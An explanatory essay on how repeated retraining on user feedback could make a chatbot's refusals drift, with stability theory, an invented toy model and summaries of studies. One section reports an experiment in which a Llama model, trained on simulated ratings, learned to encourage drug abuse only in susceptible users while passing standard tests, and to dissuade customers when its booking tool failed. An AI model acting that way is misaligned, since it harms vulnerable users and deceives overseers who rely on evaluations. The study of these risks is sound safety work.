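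Retraining stops changing a model when the model is already the best fit to the data it generates. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point, and prove that under certain conditions each round brings the model closer to it:

distance after a round ≤ (εβ / γ) × distance before

Here ε is how much the data change when the model changes. Training minimizes a penalty, where γ is how sharply the penalty rises away from its minimum and β limits how abruptly its slope can change. If εβ/γ is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance. At 1 or above, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the true answer is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever.

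The theorem can't guarantee that a chatbot will settle, because it requires a training penalty with a single, sharply defined minimum, and the penalty for a large neural network doesn't have one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any one condition fails.

Repeated retraining can also settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. A chatbot's refusal rate could therefore stop changing at a level its developer would not have chosen.

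### Users who stay or leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, consider a service whose users leave when it works badly for them. Each group of users changes in size according to a simple rule:

users next round = users this round × share who stay + new arrivals

The share who stay falls as the model's error for that group rises. The developer then retrains on whoever remains.

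One of the paper's examples has two equally large groups, one wanting the model to output −1 and the other +1. The error is the squared distance from what a group wants, and the share who stay is exp(−error). At 0, the model treats both groups equally and keeps 37% of each. This balance is unstable because a few extra users in one group pull the model toward that group, so more of its members stay and pull the model further. The equations imply that a small imbalance grows by about 10% per round. If we think of the groups as people who want a stricter chatbot and people who want a more lenient one, the chatbot could drift either way from a small initial difference.

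Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea with 1,000 online workers, who typed out tweets in African-American or Standard American English using autocomplete systems trained on different mixes of the two dialects. The workers said whether they would keep using the system, and the researchers used the answers to simulate later rounds. Training that gave extra weight to examples with high errors raised the minority group's retention from 70% to 85%, with a slight loss for the majority. The experiment measured intentions, since nobody actually left or returned.

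*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) reaches the related conclusion that training rules can seem fair in each round yet widen the gap between groups over time, if they equalize something other than what makes people leave.

In these studies, the group at risk is usually one that the model serves badly. Permissiveness-seeking users would be that group on Alder, but they would stay on Birch. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) models a market like this, in which several services retrain while groups of users move toward those that serve them better. Alder might then become stricter for the same reason that Birch became more lenient.

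### A small model of refusals

A simple model can show how strong self-selection would have to be to matter. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let d be how far the refusal rate on borderline requests has fallen below the policy's target. If the policy calls for refusing 60% of these requests and the chatbot refuses 50%, d is 0.10. Each round of retraining changes d as follows:

d(next) = (1 − L) × d + h × (p + k × d)

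- p is the share of feedback that comes from permissiveness-seeking users at the start.
- k is how much that share grows as refusals fall.
- h is the strength of training on feedback.
- L is the share of the gap that the developer corrects in each round.

Suppose p = 0.10, k = 0.5, h = 0.2 and L = 0.2. If all the feedback came from permissiveness-seeking users, one round of training would lower the refusal rate by 20 percentage points. A 10-point fall in refusals would raise these users' share of the feedback by 5 points. The table starts from a chatbot that follows its policy exactly.

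| Round | Gap with self-selection (k = 0.5) | Gap without it (k = 0) | Permissiveness-seeking share of feedback, with self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 11.0% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 11.9% |
| 3 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 12.7% |
| 5 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 14.1% |
| 10 | 13.0 | 8.9 | 16.5% |
| 20 | 17.6 | 9.9 | 18.8% |
| Eventually | 20.0 | 10.0 | 20.0% |

To find where the gap settles, set d(next) equal to d. The equation becomes L × d = hp + hk × d, so:

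resting gap = hp / (L − hk)

With these numbers, the final gap is 0.02 / (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.20, compared with 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.10 without self-selection. Self-selection doubles the final gap, but after three rounds the two versions are only half a percentage point apart. Ten rounds is plausible, since Meta went through 15 versions of its character model in little more than a year.

If hk is at least L, the gap never settles, because each point of lost refusals creates at least as much new pressure as the correction removes. The drift would end only when the chatbot refused no borderline requests. With k = 1, the gap would widen by 2 points every round.

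The ratio hk/L determines how much self-selection adds:

gap with self-selection = gap without it / (1 − hk/L)

At a ratio of 0.1, self-selection adds 11% to the gap. At 0.5 it doubles the gap, and at 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. A developer near the threshold could therefore turn a tolerable gap into a very large one by slightly relaxing its corrections.

The real k is probably well below 0.5. Comparing lenient and strict models on the same site, using LMSYS-Chat-1M, gives a rough estimate. Vicuna-13B and Alpaca had about 82 conversations with a flagged reply for every 100 with a flagged user message, while the four stricter models had about 19. But the share of conversations with a flagged user message was only 0.35 percentage points higher for the two lenient models. Dividing this by the 63-point difference in leniency gives a k of about 0.006. The same calculation for Vicuna-33B, which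 had the unusual concentration of sexual requests, gives about 0.26. If h and L are equal, as in the example, self-selection would add less than 1% to the resting gap at the lower k and about 35% at the higher one.

These estimates are crude. They are based on conversations instead of feedback, and on flagged messages instead of borderline requests. A handful of people may have produced Vicuna-33B's excess. Visitors to one site also had less time to move to the chatbots they preferred than people choosing between products over several years, so the true k could be higher for competing products.

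### Measuring the feedback from successive models

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyzes an equation of the same form. One example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the ones with high predictions, which increases their watch time. Each new model learns partly from a stable signal, such as the quality of the videos, and partly from the previous model's influence. If that influence is strong enough, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that a large enough penalty on large predictions always makes the predictions settle. In the refusal model, the correction L has the same effect.

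Hardt's stable signal is the part of the data that doesn't depend on the model, and it isn't necessarily desirable. For refusals, it would include ordinary users' dislike of being refused. Retraining could settle and still leave the chatbot more permissive than its policy.

He also shows that three consecutive models are enough to measure the strength of the feedback. In the refusal example, the gap grows by 1.8 points in the second round and 1.62 in the third. The ratio of these changes, 0.9, equals 1 − L + hk, so a developer who knew h and L could calculate k without waiting for the gap to settle.

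This would be difficult with a real chatbot because the method assumes nothing else changes between rounds. The example depends on a difference of 0.18 points, whereas OpenAI's published failure rate for hate content rose by almost 11 points between GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant.

### What dampens the cycle, and what it costs

Developers can reduce the resting gap by changing any of the four quantities.

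| Measure | Changed values | Resting gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.0 points |
| Cap on each user's feedback | p = 0.05, k = 0.25 | 6.7 |
| Less weight on feedback | h = 0.1 | 6.7 |
| Stronger correction toward the policy | L = 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Separate adult product | p = 0.02, k = 0.1 | 2.2 |

The three middle results are identical because halving the permissiveness-seeking share, halving the weight on all feedback and doubling the correction have the same effect on the formula. A developer could therefore choose among them by cost.

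Capping how much feedback each user can give works best when a few people produce most of the permissiveness-seeking feedback, as seems likely on anonymous services. But a cap also discards feedback from other heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot's most active users completed more of their tasks than light users, although their measure partly reflects how concrete the requests were. With a cap, the developer would learn less from the people who know the product best. A cap also requires identifying each user, and people can open several accounts.

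**Filtering out users.** *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) simulated people labeling messages as safe or unsafe. Half were helpful and half were trolls who gave wrong labels. A classifier trained on everyone's labels made errors 31% of the time. Removing all the trolls' data reduced the error rate to 8%, compared with 4% when everyone was helpful. The remaining difference came from having less data. When trolls marked unsafe messages as safe but labeled safe ones correctly, the error rate was still 21%.

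Unlike these trolls, who gave wrong answers on purpose, permissiveness-seeking users usually report what they really want, so a filter for dishonest or inconsistent ratings might miss them. A filter based on what people ask for would catch more of them, but it could also exclude novelists and people with questions about sexual health, whose complaints about false refusals are useful.

Filtering also conflicts with the remedy that Hashimoto and colleagues proposed for neglected groups. Their method gives extra weight to the examples with the highest errors. Applied to a chatbot, it could amplify users' complaints about correct refusals. They acknowledge that high-error examples from an adversary can look like those from a minority, and leave open whether one method can handle both.

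**A fixed safety reward.** A separate safety reward, like the one Meta used in its heart-reaction experiment, raises L. It has to stay tied to the written policy, because if the developer updated it with the same users' ratings, it would drift along with the chatbot. It also requires paid experts and regular updates for new kinds of requests. If it is too strong, the chatbot will refuse harmless requests, which can also happen when refusal validation pushes a reward model's scores toward refusing.

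**Separate adult products.** Moving erotic use to an age-checked product with its own training data would lower both p and k for the main chatbot. But the adult product would start with a much higher share of permissiveness-seeking feedback. With p = 0.6 and the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives a resting gap of 120 points, so the product would end up granting every request near the edge of its own, looser policy. To keep the gap at 10 points, the developer could reduce h to 0.05 and raise L to about 0.33. The main drawbacks are age checks, a second model to maintain, and tighter supervision where users are least likely to welcome it.

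### Experiments with repeated training on feedback

The small model uses a single refusal rate, but a chatbot can behave differently with different users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over many rounds. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs. At first, every simulated user rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and within a few rounds it was doing so.

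The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way, while the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in the susceptible users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart using background information in the conversation, and the result held even when that information didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

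A similar effect on refusals would be hard to detect. Suppose a chatbot refuses 60% of borderline requests, as its policy requires, and then stops refusing 2% of its users but treats everyone else the same. If all users send equally many borderline requests, the overall refusal rate falls by 1.2 percentage points. Tests might show no change if their prompts lack those users' characteristic cues. In the experiment with 2% susceptible users, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

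Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing in safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's test scores, which could give false reassurance. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the therapy setting, though, the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the filter classified as harmless. In a ticket-booking setting where the booking tool failed, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming success, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead.

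The researchers simulated these users, chose which ones would reward harmful advice, and kept the proportion of susceptible users the same in every round. The experiment therefore shows that a small minority of users can strongly affect how a chatbot treats people in that minority, but not that such a minority would grow.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested repeated training over a longer period, in 127 simulations of up to a year. Each day a small language model worked through tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. On an online shopping test, training with a judge that knew the true outcomes raised the model's score from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. A model with this judge stayed between 55 and 64 for the rest of a year, so repeated training was not harmful in itself.

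The results were worse when the judge read simulated customers' reactions. One version mistook polite remarks, such as "thanks for trying", for approval. Three of the five models trained with it fell to between 0 and 3 points after the first night and never recovered. Across the three versions of this judge, seven of the 20 models trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven collapsed. Early errors mattered so much because each night's training set was very small, which would be less of a problem for a company with millions of users.

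A stricter version accepted only clear verdicts. After two weeks, four of its five models scored 53 to 60, compared with 63 under the judge that knew the outcomes. By day 60, the four had fallen to between 9 and 22. They had learned from about two attempts a day, while the judge that knew the outcomes supplied about 20. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this shortage caused the decline. If it did, filtering too strictly would do harm that appears only after many rounds.

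Customers in this study thanked the model for failures, whereas chatbot users often object to correct refusals. In both cases, people's reactions differ from the standard the developer wants to train toward. In a customer-service test where customers couldn't see whether the model had completed their request, 80% of the attempts the judge accepted were failures. Users who object to a refusal may similarly know nothing about the policy or the harm it is meant to prevent.

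### Has anyone measured the full cycle?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence from real conversations. It examines whether chatbots and their users reinforce each other's beliefs. Its mathematical model also has a threshold. People and the chatbot converge on the truth unless they trust each other's beliefs enough to pass that threshold, in which case they count the same evidence repeatedly and become confident in something false.

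Using WildChat, Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after new GPT versions came out and stayed lower, though in some cases it increased over time. They interpret the drops as the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs. But the drops could also reflect a change in who was using the site. Because the study measured the variety of ideas, it can't show whether refusals weakened or whether weaker refusals attracted users.

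A company could test the refusal cycle by training two successors to its chatbot in every round, one on everyone's feedback and the other only on feedback from people who had joined before the first round, weighted to keep the original mix of users. Any extra loss of refusals in the first successor would be due to self-selection.

With the invented numbers above, the two chatbots would differ by about 1.5 points after five rounds and 4.1 points after ten. If each refused about half of borderline requests, the company would need roughly 18,000 test prompts per chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting the five-round difference, but only about 2,300 for the ten-round difference. If k is as low as most of the LMSYS data suggest, even 18,000 prompts per chatbot would be too few to detect the difference.
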